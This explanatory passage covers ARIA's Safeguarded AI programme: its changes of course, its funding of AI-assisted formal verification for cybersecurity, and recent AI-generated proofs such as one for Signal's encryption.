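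In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

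ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems such as power grids. The original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use it. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considered international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. In her 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, she made society's resilience to AI the main goal and cybersecurity the first application.

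These decisions are weak evidence about whether action checks are feasible. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of AI developers, before anyone had tested a complete gatekeeper on a power grid. The programme has therefore not yet shown which of the four tasks would have been hardest there.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects that use AI to prove properties of software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. These projects avoid much of the modelling problem, because people designed the software and hardware and can describe them far more precisely than a household or an economy. According to ARIA's call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of experts tries to break what they produce. This is a useful test of the specifications, because the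 experts may find a weakness that the proof never covered.

Finding the proof used to take most of the effort in verifying software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about one line per person per day. AI is changing this quickly. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the proof language. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the models didn't have to work out what the programs should do.

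In a much larger example from November 2026, a Google DeepMind team proved that the encryption software in the messaging app Signal matches its specification, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. AI agents first wrote a formal model of the processor and operating system, and then the specification. About 1.2 million lines of proof covered the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million showed that the program's instructions do what they should. Most of the agents' work thus went into the check, even though the model described a machine that people had designed. But the agents did this work themselves and flagged only 1% of the code for people to review.

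Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will pay more attention to a system's specification and the assumptions behind it, because trust in the system will rest more on them. She calls getting these right for a real system "genuinely hard". ARIA is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases so that people can review them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another round of funding for applications beyond cybersecurity.
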